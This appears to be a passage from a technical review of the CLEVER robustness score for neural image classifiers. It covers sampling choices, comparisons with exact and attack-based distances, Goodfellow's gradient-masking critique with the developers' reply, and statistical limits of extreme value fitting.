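An untargeted score needs one such run for every rival class. With 999 rivals and 500 batches, a single image would take about 29 days on ResNet-50. In *CLEVER*, the guide to the original software, Zhang suggests using only the class with the second-highest score at x0, since it is usually one of the easiest to reach. This shortcut can miss the closest class, because a class with a lower score at x0 can be closer if its margin falls faster.

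The guide gives an example for ResNet-50 and a photograph of a bustard, using 100 batches of 512 samples. The ℓ2 scores were 0.132 for the runner-up class, ptarmigan, 0.612 for a randomly chosen class, pay-phone, and 0.644 for the least likely class, chickadee. An attack succeeded for these classes at distances of 0.160, 0.820 and 0.853, respectively. For ptarmigan, the ℓ1 score was 0.993 and the ℓ∞ score was 0.00062. Scores vary slightly from run to run because the samples are random.

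A larger batch pushes each maximum closer to L, while more batches give the fit more data. Weng and colleagues computed ℓ2 scores with 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches and found that 50 or 100 were usually enough for the ImageNet networks. Most MNIST and CIFAR scores also barely changed. The exception was again the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, for which they recommend more samples. They advise starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score settles. A settled score shows that more samples of the same kind wouldn't change the fit much, but a steep region too small for any of the samples to hit would not affect the score.

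### The sampling radius

R affects both the score's cap and the samples. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) caps the score for the same reason that a certified Lipschitz radius is capped. The original program prints g(x0)/L_est without the cap, so users have to apply the cap themselves.

A large R can make a score much too small, because slopes far from x0 count as much as those nearby. For the one-input margin in the previous section, R = 5 puts 40% of the samples on the steep part, and the score is 0.3, while the true distance is 1.2.

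In high dimensions, a large R also places nearly all the samples far from the input. Half the volume of a d-dimensional ball lies more than 2^(−1/d)·R from its centre. For a CIFAR image this distance is 0.9998R, so with R = 5 almost every sample is very close to 5 away from the image. The average ℓ2 scores on the CIFAR networks were all 0.62 or less, so the gradients used to compute those scores came from much further away than the perturbations they were meant to describe.

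In ℓ∞, a radius of 5 is even larger relative to the data. Pixel values in these experiments span a range of 1, and a random shift between −5 and 5 keeps a given pixel inside that range only one time in ten. The published algorithm doesn't exclude points with pixels outside the range, so practically none of the points it samples are valid images. Weng and colleagues didn't try other radii, so their results don't show how much the scores depend on the radius.

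### Slopes between pairs of points

The idea of fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to estimate a Lipschitz constant is older than CLEVER. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz Constant of a Function*, needed such constants for algorithms that search for the global minimum of a function. They sampled pairs of points and computed the slope between the two points of each pair,

|g(x) − g(y)|/‖x − y‖.

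They then took the largest slope in each fixed-size sample, fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and used its location parameter as the estimate. The method requires no gradients.

Wood and Zhang worked with functions of one variable, which have only one direction to measure. With many inputs, the line between two random points almost never runs in the steepest direction. For a linear margin with weights w, the ℓ2 slope between two points is ‖w‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and the line. For a random line in d dimensions, this cosine is typically around 1/√d, or 1/55 for a CIFAR image. Taking the largest of many slopes helps, but not enough. The gradient norm avoids this problem because it gives the steepest slope at a point directly.

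Weng and colleagues tested the older estimator on their networks. The averages below are ℓ2 distances for random target classes on two seven-layer convolutional networks.

| Network | CLEVER | Score from pairwise slopes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.227 | 9.619 | 2.005 |
| CIFAR | 0.146 | 2.497 | 0.372 |

The attack distance is an upper bound on r0, so the scores from pairwise slopes are, on average, at least five to seven times the true distance. (The table shows them before the cap at R = 5.)

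Other methods choose the points differently. Luo and colleagues use gradient-based optimisation to search for the point with the largest gradient norm. This needs second derivatives, so it doesn't work directly on a ReLU network, where the gradient is constant on each linear piece and small steps don't show where its norm is larger. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) proposes non-uniform sampling with an upper-confidence-bound rule, which favours regions where a large value still seems possible. Its estimator converges to the correct value as the number of samples grows but, like CLEVER's, gives no guarantee for a finite number of samples.

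### The second-order score

The first-order formula applies the steepest slope to the whole path, which is too pessimistic if the gradient at x0 is much smaller than L. In their paper on extensions, Weng and colleagues account for this using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes. For every δ in the ball,

g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − b‖δ‖ − a‖δ‖²/2,

where b is the dual norm of the gradient at x0 and a is now the largest operator norm of the Hessian in the ball. The right-hand side reaches zero at

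‖δ‖ = (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x0)))/a,

and the second-order score is this distance, again capped at R. Backpropagation gives b exactly. To estimate a, the program samples points as before, finds the norm of the Hessian at each one by power iteration, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. The method covers only ℓ2 and requires a network with second derivatives, such as one with tanh activations.

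For the margin 3 − x − x²/2 at x0 = 0, a and b are both 1, so the second-order radius is −1 + √7 ≈ 1.65, which is the true distance to the decision boundary. The steepest slope within R = 2 of x0 is 3, so the first-order radius is only 1.

The results on a real network were less clear. Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR, using 100 batches of 200 samples for each score.

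| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with a larger second-order score | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

The second-order score was usually larger only for the runner-up class, probably because the margin to this class is small. When g(x0) is small, the formula is close to g(x0)/b and depends mainly on the exact gradient at x0, but the worst curvature anywhere in the ball matters more as g(x0) grows. A larger score is an improvement only if it stays below r0, which nobody has computed for this network.

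### CLEVER in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

CLEVER scores can be computed with the original program or with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks, defences and robustness measures that works with most common machine learning frameworks. The library's function `clever_t` computes the score for one target class, and `clever_u` takes the minimum over all rival classes. Both support the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

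The *art.metrics* documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists no default for the sampling radius, the number of batches or the batch size, so two published scores are comparable only if these settings are reported for both. The toolbox starts the fit from a single value of the shape parameter, 1 by default, whereas the original program tries seven.

Another setting, `pool_factor`, controls the size of the pool of random points from which the toolbox draws its batches. By default, the pool is ten times the batch size. With batches of 1,024, it has 10,240 points, so 500 batches use at most 10,240 different gradients instead of 512,000. About one batch in ten contains the point with the largest gradient norm in the pool, so roughly 50 of the 500 maxima are the same number. The fit treats the maxima as independent samples, but increasing the number of batches without enlarging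 the pool adds little information about L.

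## How close do CLEVER scores come to the true distance?

In 2018, CLEVER's developers reported that on two very small networks, the average score was a little over half the average true distance, r0. On some larger networks, they found individual scores above r0. Measuring the error directly requires knowing r0, which at the time Reluplex could compute only for MNIST networks with fewer than 100 neurons. For larger networks, researchers had to compare the score with an attack distance.

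### Exact distances on two small networks

In their Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues computed exact distances for the two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer and for a three-layer one. They used runner-up, random and least likely target classes for both. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances over 100 images.

| Network | Target | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
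| 2 layers | Runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0235 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 |
| 2 layers | Random | 0.0309 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 2 layers | Least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0662 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 |
| 3 layers | Runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0223 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 |
| 3 layers | Random | 0.0229 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 3 layers | Least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0566 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 |

CLEVER's average is 53% to 57% of the exact average in every row, while Fast-Lin's is 29% to 46%. On these networks, the attack gave a much closer estimate of r0 than either, at 4% to 19% above the exact value, although Weng and colleagues describe the CLEVER score as close to the true distance.

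The Lipschitz formula is conservative, which lowers the CLEVER score, while missing steep gradients raises it. These errors partly cancel, and the averages in the table show only the net result, so we can't use them to judge how well CLEVER estimated the local Lipschitz constant L.

In ℓ2, where Reluplex could not supply exact distances, solving the linear programmes for every layer certified an average radius larger than the average CLEVER score in four of six cases. These were all three targets on the two-layer network and the runner-up target on the three-layer network. With random targets on the two-layer network, for example, the certified average was 0.918 and the average score was 0.843. Since a certified radius cannot exceed the true distance, it was closer to that distance on average in these four cases. Computing it took between 21 and 58 seconds per image.

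With random targets, Reluplex took an average of 38 seconds per image to compute the exact distance on the two-layer network and 11.6 hours on the three-layer network. At that rate, 100 images would take 48 days on a single processor core.

### Larger networks without exact distances

For larger networks, Weng and colleagues could only place the score between a certificate and an attack. These are average ℓ∞ distances for random targets:

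| Network | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | Attack | CLEVER as a share of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0708 | 0.1291 | 55% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0717 | 0.1484 | 48% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.1303 | 61% |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0147 | 0.0235 | 63% |
| CIFAR, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0131 | 0.0187 | 70% |
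| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0112 | 0.0218 | 51% |

As the networks get deeper, Fast-Lin's radius drops from about a quarter of the attack distance to about a twentieth. CLEVER scores show no such decline, ranging from 53% to 77% of the attack distance in ℓ2 and from 39% to 52% in ℓ1.

The scores are a steady share of the attack distance, but this does not prove that they are lower bounds. On the six-layer CIFAR network, the average true distance could be anywhere from 0.0009 to 0.0187, so it could be as little as a fifteenth of the average score. Judging by the small networks, the true distance is probably much nearer to the attack distance, but nobody had an exact value to confirm this.

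### Scores above the attack distance

An attack distance is never smaller than r0, so a CLEVER score above the attack distance for the same image cannot be a lower bound on r0, even when r0 is unknown.

In the CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the results of two attacks on 11 networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to reach the target class. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) repeatedly shifts each pixel by a small step in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, which suits the ℓ∞ norm. Weng and colleagues used 500 test images for each MNIST and CIFAR network and 100 for each ImageNet network, skipping images that the network misclassified. Both attacks succeeded on all the remaining images.

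With three kinds of target on each network, this gives 33 average scores in ℓ2. Five of them are higher than the average Carlini–Wagner distance:

| Network | Target | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
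| CIFAR, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

If every score were a valid lower bound, no score would exceed the attack distance for the same image, so the average score could not exceed the average attack distance. It does in each row, so each row includes at least one image whose score is above r0.

In the first row, the average score exceeds the average attack distance by 3.312 − 2.349 = 0.963. The algorithm caps every score at 5, so no single score can exceed its attack distance by more than 5. More than 0.963/5, or about 19%, of the images must therefore have a score above their attack distance.

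On the CIFAR network with one hidden layer, CLEVER scores also barely reflect how much harder it is to reach an unlikely class. The average attack distance rises from 0.262 for the runner-up class to 0.673 for a random class and 1.123 for the least likely class, but the corresponding scores are 0.599, 0.597 and 0.620.

For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues counted the individual images whose ℓ2 score was larger than the Carlini–Wagner distance:

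| Network | Least likely | Random | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

The CLEVER score and the attack distance were fairly close in the Inception-v3 cases, but up to a quarter of the scores for this network were demonstrably not lower bounds on the true distance.

The true share could be higher, because a score below the attack distance can still be above r0. The measured share also depends heavily on the attack. On Inception-v3 with random targets, I-FGSM was the weaker attack, with an average ℓ2 distance of 2.261 compared with 0.595 for Carlini–Wagner. No score exceeded the I-FGSM distance for the same image, while 23% exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance.

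In ℓ∞, no ImageNet score was larger than either attack distance. But with random targets, the scores averaged only 0.002 on all three networks, compared with average attack distances of 0.010 to 0.012 for I-FGSM. This gap makes it easy for a score to stay below the attack distance, and it leaves r0 uncertain by a factor of five or six even if all the scores are valid.

Weng and colleagues also suggest using the gap to judge attacks. They interpret the small ℓ2 gaps on most ImageNet images as evidence that the Carlini–Wagner attack is nearly optimal. This inference is valid only if the score is a lower bound, which the comparison was supposed to check.

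### Untargeted scores

Untargeted scores did better in the same paper. For all eight MNIST and CIFAR networks, the average score over 100 images was below the attack distance in both norms. The average ℓ2 score was 0.833 for the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, compared with an attack distance of 1.337, and 0.219 for the CIFAR network with one hidden layer, compared with 0.253.

An untargeted score is the smallest of nine targeted scores, so one score that is too high does no harm as long as the score for another class is low enough. A user who computes only the runner-up class's score to save time loses this protection. On the network with bounded ReLUs, the average runner-up score was 1.583, nearly twice the average untargeted score, although the two averages cover different numbers of images.

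### Do the scores rank models correctly?

A score that is wrong by a constant factor could still show which of two models is more robust. Weng and colleagues make this kind of claim when they report that CLEVER scores agree with the robustness indicated by attacks and are higher for defended networks.

They tested two defences on a seven-layer convolutional network. Defensive distillation retrains a network on the class probabilities that the original network produced, and the other defence replaces ordinary ReLUs with bounded ones. The results below are ℓ2 averages with the least likely class as the target.

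| Dataset | Defence | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 1.257 | 2.377 |
| MNIST | Distillation | 1.532 | 2.644 |
| MNIST | Bounded ReLU | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| CIFAR | None | 0.156 | 0.836 |
| CIFAR | Distillation | 0.347 | 2.065 |
| CIFAR | Bounded ReLU | 0.140 | 0.407 |

On CIFAR, the two rankings agree. Distillation comes first and bounded ReLU last for all three kinds of target. Weng and colleagues therefore conclude that bounded ReLU is an ineffective defence on CIFAR.

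On MNIST, the distilled network has both a higher CLEVER score and a larger attack distance than the undefended one in ℓ2. Bounded ReLU raises the score for one target to 2.6 times its original value, but the attack distance falls by about 1%. For the other two targets, the scores rise by 60% or more, while the attack distance again falls slightly. The bounded ReLU network's scores were still changing as the number of samples grew, so sampling error probably accounts for part of the increase.

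The attack distances make it unlikely that bounded ReLU gives a 2.6-fold improvement on MNIST. The average true distance with bounded ReLUs is at most 2.349, so for an improvement that large, the undefended network's average would have to be 0.89 or less. The attack would then have overestimated that average by a factor of at least 2.7, compared with at most 1.19 on the small networks whose exact distances are known. Attack distances are only upper bounds, however, so they don't prove that bounded ReLU gives no protection.

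The choice of norm also matters. In ℓ∞, distillation on MNIST raises the average CLEVER score for least likely targets from 0.090 to 0.103 but lowers the I-FGSM distance from 0.313 to 0.283. The two measures also move in opposite directions for the other targets.

For the three ImageNet networks with random targets, the ℓ2 rankings are exactly reversed:

| Network | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
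| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 |

The attack distances differ by less than 9%, so their order could easily change with another sample of images. The CLEVER scores, however, suggest that Inception-v3 is 56% more robust than ResNet-50, which the attack distances don't support.

Attacks can rank models incorrectly too. With random targets, the two-layer network is the more robust of the two small MNIST networks, with an average exact distance of 0.0777 compared with 0.0682 for the three-layer network. CLEVER ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.0428 and 0.0385, but the attack gives a slightly larger distance for the three-layer network. When the target is the runner-up class, the attack ranks them correctly and CLEVER doesn't, though the exact distances differ by only 2%. Two networks are too few to tell which measure ranks models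 better in general.

### Other studies

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) used the score in a larger comparison of 18 ImageNet models. It used 1,000 images for the attacks but only 100 for CLEVER, because the scores took more computation. It again left out misclassified images, which can make a comparison unfair because a less accurate model's average may come from easier images. To check for this, the study repeated its experiments on 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, and the results were consistent with the main ones.

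All the accuracy measurements above come from CLEVER's own developers and cover networks and attacks from 2018. Luo and colleagues' 2026 review explains how CLEVER uses extreme value theory, but that explanation includes no measurement of CLEVER's error.

*Attack as Defense* (2021) uses CLEVER scores to compare the robustness of adversarial examples with that of ordinary inputs. For this purpose, the scores only need to differ between the two groups. The paper also describes CLEVER as able to calculate the minimal perturbation that produces an adversarial example, but the score only estimates a lower bound on that perturbation's size.

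*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) argues that CLEVER fails to provide a lower bound on models whose gradients are uninformative. Gradient masking also makes many attacks overestimate the true distance, r0. On such a model, the score can be far above r0 and still be below the attack distance, so comparing the score with the attack distance would not reveal the error.

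## Why can a CLEVER score be too high?

A CLEVER score is too high when random samples miss steep slopes and the resulting overestimate is larger than the underestimate from the conservative Lipschitz formula. The score alone doesn't show which is larger.

### What a valid score requires

Suppose the ball contains the nearest adversarial example and the cap at R doesn't apply. Then the ratio of the score to the true distance is

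score/r0 = (L/L_est) · (g(x0)/L)/r0.

The factor L/L_est is greater than 1 when the samples miss the steepest slopes. The rest is at most 1, because g(x0)/L is a certified radius. L cancels, so the score is at most r0 exactly when

L_est ≥ g(x0)/r0.

The right-hand side is the average rate at which the margin falls along the shortest path to the boundary. CLEVER can therefore underestimate L and still give a valid lower bound. In Example A with the original input (−1, 0), the margin is 3, r0 is 2 and the steepest slope is 2, but the average rate is only 1.5. Any estimate from 1.5 to 2 gives a valid score, but an estimate of 1.2 gives a score of 2.5, which is greater than r0. Checking this condition requires knowing r0, the distance the score is meant to bound.

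### Example B: a steep region that random samples miss

Example B has 784 inputs, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, and depends only on their mean m:

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₈₄)/784

g(x) = 1.5 − 0.5·ReLU(m + 1) − 10·ReLU(m − 0.25)

The original input is all zeros, where g = 1, and the ball is the ℓ∞ ball with R = 1. As m rises from zero, g falls at a rate of 0.5 until m = 0.25 and at a rate of 10.5 after that. Beyond m = 0.25, g = 3.5 − 10.5m, which reaches zero at m = 1/3. Raising every input by 1/3 brings m to 1/3, and no smaller ℓ∞ change can do so because the mean can't rise by more than the largest change to any single input. Therefore r0 = 1/3.

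CLEVER can find the steep part only if at least one sample has m above 0.25. Each coordinate of a sample is a random number between −1 and 1, so positive and negative values mostly cancel in the mean. Hoeffding's inequality states that for n independent numbers between −1 and 1, each with expected value zero, the probability that their mean is at least t is at most e^(−nt²/2). With n = 784 and t = 0.25, this is e^(−24.5), or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The chance that any of 512,000 samples reaches the steep part is therefore below 1 in 80,000.

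In practice, the gradient norm is 0.5 at every sample. Because these values have no spread to fit, the original program uses the largest one, so L_est = 0.5 and g(x0)/L_est = 2. The cap reduces the score to 1.0, which is three times the true distance.

Linear relaxation certifies every radius below 1/3 for this network. For ε between 0.25 and 1, the neuron with input m + 1 is always active. The other neuron is unstable, but its upper line touches the ReLU at the end of the range, where m = ε. The bound on the margin is smallest at the same point, so its minimum equals the true minimum, 3.5 − 10.5ε, which is positive when ε < 1/3.

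The exact Lipschitz constant for R = 1 is 10.5. With that constant, the formula would give a radius of 0.095, which is 3.5 times too small. But sampling makes L_est 21 times too small, so the uncapped score is six times the true distance.

The score also changes completely with the sampling radius:

| Sampling radius R | L_est | CLEVER score | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
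| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.095 | 0.333 |

For R = 5, the samples spread so widely that about one in 130 lands in the steep part, and nearly every batch of 1,024 contains several such samples. For R = 0.25, the score is valid only because of the cap.

A simple attack succeeds on Example B in one step. The gradient at x0 has the same sign in every coordinate, so a step of size 0.34 along the signs raises m to 0.34, where the margin is −0.07. The gradient points towards the nearest adversarial example, but CLEVER overestimates the distance to it because it uses only the gradient's size at random points. We built this network to have a rare steep region, and the overestimates measured on trained networks are much smaller.

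### The staircase argument

Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative without making the model robust. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Ian Goodfellow shows how it can defeat CLEVER. He takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and rounds its input with a staircase function,

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number and c is the number of steps per unit. With c = 255, the rounding reduces each input to 8 bits, the usual precision of a digital image.

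The staircase is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of the combined network is zero at almost every random sample. L_est is then zero, and only the cap R limits the score. With the usual R = 5, every image would score 5 for every rival class. But the network is hardly any safer, because an adversarial image stored with 8 bits per colour passes through the rounding unchanged.

CLEVER only applies to Lipschitz continuous functions, and the staircase isn't one because of its jumps. To meet this objection, Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance that a sample lands on one as small as we like.

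The ramps have to be extremely narrow to hide the gradient from CLEVER. In Goodfellow's drawing, they take up a fifth of each step. At that width, about 157 of the 784 values in an MNIST sample would be on ramps, where the slope is 5 instead of 1. For an ℓ∞ ball, the gradient norm adds up all the coordinates, so it would be about as large as without the staircase. A full CLEVER run draws about 400 million coordinate values. For nearly all runs to miss every ramp, the ramps could take up no more than about one ten-billionth of each step.

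The exact Lipschitz constant would not help with such ramps either, because it could be up to ten billion times as large as before, making the certified radius practically zero. Sampling would give a score of R, while the true distance would barely have changed.

Goodfellow also argues that CLEVER's theory never strictly applies on a digital computer. Numbers there have limited precision, so every computed function is either constant or changes in small jumps. This is correct, but it applies equally to every method that uses derivatives, and such tiny jumps rarely matter for a trained network. (Verifiers have rounding problems of their own.)

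Goodfellow's example of saturated sigmoids is more practical. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and a program that computes the slope from that value gets zero. A network with very steep sigmoids could be saturated at nearly every sample and change abruptly in between, like the staircase. CLEVER only estimates a bound and gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

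### The developers' reply

Weng and colleagues replied in their paper on extensions of CLEVER. They use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced to attack networks with masked gradients. A transformation such as rounding changes an image only slightly, so h(x) is close to x. The modified sampling works as follows:

1. Draw a random point x in the ball.
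2. Apply the transformation to get h(x).
3. Run the network on h(x) and compute the gradient with respect to h(x), leaving the transformation out of the backward pass.
4. Use the norm of this gradient as the sample.

The test used a 121-layer DenseNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 images and 200 batches of 1,024 samples. One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other compressed the image as a JPEG at 75% quality. The table gives average ℓ2 values.

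| Target class | No transformation | 3 bits per channel | JPEG | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

With substituted gradients, the scores fell by 22–28% for reduced bit depth and 19–22% for JPEG. Without the substitution, rounding would have pushed every score up to the cap. Weng and colleagues conclude that neither transformation makes the network more robust, and that their results resolve Goodfellow's concerns.

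The reply does settle the case where the transformation is known and barely changes its input. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knows about the staircase and removes it. Weng and colleagues say this is the intended use, since CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input.

But the resulting score is for the network without the transformation, and it is not necessarily a lower bound for the network with it. Reducing a channel to 3 bits turns brightness levels 0 to 31 into 0 and levels 32 to 63 into 32. If one value in the image rises from 31 to 32, the network's input changes by 32 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the image changes by 0.004 and the network's input by 0.125. If the DenseNet scores use this scale, changing a single value can move the network's input further than the average runner-up score of 0.102.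 Even an exact Lipschitz constant for the original network would not rule out an adversarial example at a much smaller distance than the score. The paper gives only one attack distance per target class, presumably for the untransformed network, so it doesn't show how close such examples are.

Weng and colleagues' answer on numerical precision is weaker. They treat this as a problem for black-box attacks, which estimate gradients from small differences in the output, and point out that CLEVER uses backpropagation instead. But the exact derivative of a staircase function is also zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation doesn't help unless the user substitutes another gradient. Weng and colleagues also say that saturation doesn't affect CLEVER because it uses the logits. Using the logits avoids saturation in the final softmax, but sigmoids in the hidden layers can still saturate.

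Their technique also requires the network to have a particular layer that can be left out. Example B is an ordinary ReLU network whose gradients are all correct, so it has no such layer, and substituting gradients would not change its score.

### Masking that arises in training

Some networks have masked gradients even though nobody added a masking layer. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, including some that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the comparison, is a standard combination of several attacks.

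| Training method | No attack | One-step attack | Multi-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, one-step | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, multi-step | 53.5 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

After one-step adversarial training, the one-step attack raises accuracy from 71% to 77%, but the multi-step attack reduces it to zero. The network has learned to make one particular attack fail without becoming robust.

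This kind of masking does not necessarily raise a CLEVER score. Gomes found that on the masked networks, the loss rises sharply close to the image and then drops again along the gradient. The gradients near the image are therefore large. CLEVER uses only their size, not their direction, so they would tend to lower the score. The staircase, by contrast, raises the score by making the sampled gradients too small. This comparison is tentative because Gomes measured the loss, while CLEVER uses the margin.

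Researchers look for several signs of masking:

- Attacks without access to gradients do better than attacks that use them.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Allowing larger perturbations doesn't reduce accuracy.

Gomes adds another sign, a large gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. Checking for these signs is useful for judging attack results, but Example B shows none of them, and its CLEVER score is still three times too high.

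### Does the extreme value theorem apply?

As in Example A, the gradient norm of any ReLU network takes only finitely many values, so its batch maxima have no limit distribution of the kind the theorem requires. A continuous distribution can still fit these maxima if the largest value, L, practically never occurs in a batch. The fit then describes the values below L that the samples reach, and its end point equals L only if the same pattern continues up to L.

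A small change to Example B shows how this can fail. Suppose the gradient norm on the shallow part varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of always being 0.5. The largest of 1,024 samples is then at most 0.5 − s with probability close to e^(−10,240s), so it approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution with end point 0.5 and shape parameter 1. The observed maxima would fit this distribution almost perfectly, and L_est would be about 0.5. L would still be 10.5, but no test on the observed maxima can detect a region that none of the samples reached.

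Even when a limit exists, the distribution of a batch's maximum may be far from it. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives error bounds for several distributions. For uniform samples, the distribution of the maximum differs from its reverse Weibull limit by at most (ln n + 1)/n, which is 0.008 for a batch of 1,024. For normal samples, the error shrinks roughly as 1/ln n, so a batch a thousand times as large would only halve it. The gradient norm of a large network combines the effects of many neurons, so its distribution may well be closer to normal than to uniform over the range that the samples reach.

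The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rarely rejected the fitted distributions in Weng and colleagues' experiments, which is some evidence that they describe the observed maxima well. The evidence is limited because the standard test rejects too rarely when the distribution was fitted to the same data. With 500 maxima, the standard test at the 5% level allows a gap of up to 0.061 between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. For a normal distribution with its mean and spread fitted to the same data, the correct limit is about 0.040. A reverse Weibull distribution has three fitted parameters and also needs a stricter limit than the standard one.

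### Estimating the end point

Even if the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution exactly, its end point can be hard to estimate. Maximum likelihood normally gives estimates whose errors shrink in a predictable way as the data grow, but the theory behind this assumes that the range of possible values doesn't depend on the unknown parameters. Here the end point is itself an unknown parameter. Smith studied the problem in 1985, and *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) restates his results. In terms of the shape parameter c, they are:

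| Shape parameter | Maximum likelihood estimates |
|---|---|
| c > 2 | have the usual properties |
| 1 < c < 2 | generally exist, but without the usual properties |
| c < 1 | are unlikely to be obtainable |

For c < 1, the density grows without limit towards the end point. Moving the end point down towards the largest observed maximum then makes the likelihood arbitrarily large, so no maximum-likelihood estimate exists. *Estimation Method under Three-Parameter Generalized Exponential Model* (Prajapat, Mitra and Kundu, 2024) describes the same problem for several related distributions and avoids it by first estimating the shape and scale from a statistic that doesn't depend on the location. A program that just tries to maximize the likelihood would take the largest sample as L_est. The extrapolation would then add nothing, and the score would be the highest that the samples allow.

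When c is large, the estimates have their usual properties in theory, but the end point lies far beyond the data. In the ten-dimensional example used earlier to introduce extreme value theory, the gradient norm had a single peak of 2, which gave c = 10, and the end point was about eight standard deviations above the average batch maximum. With the same kind of peak and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image, c would be 3,072. A typical batch maximum would be about 0.0045, and the end point of 2 would be about 2,400 standard deviations above it.

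No fit to 500 maxima can extrapolate that far, because distributions with c = 100 and c = 3,000 look almost the same over the range of the data, while the distance from the data to the end point differs by a factor of 30. The penalty in the original program, which keeps the parameters from growing too large, favours the nearer end point and so a higher score. Nobody knows which values of c describe the true peaks of trained networks, so this example shows a possible failure but not how often it happens.

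### Extreme value methods since CLEVER

More recent work has mostly applied extreme value theory to other problems. A 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still presents CLEVER as the extreme value method for local Lipschitz constants. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) introduces SPADE, which detects inputs that are extreme compared with the training data so that the classifier can abstain. Its guarantee for adversarial examples covers only perturbations above a minimum size, whereas a robustness radius covers those below a maximum size.

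*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict how often a language model will produce harmful answers once it has many users. For each test question, they measure the probability of a harmful answer. They transform these probabilities so that the upper tail should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, fit the line to the ten highest values, and extend it to a larger number of questions. Using 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

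Jones and colleagues could measure these errors because they forecast the maximum of a finite sample, which they could then draw. CLEVER estimates the maximum over every point in a ball. More samples can show that such an estimate is too low, but they can never confirm that it is high enough.

### Sampling methods with a stated confidence

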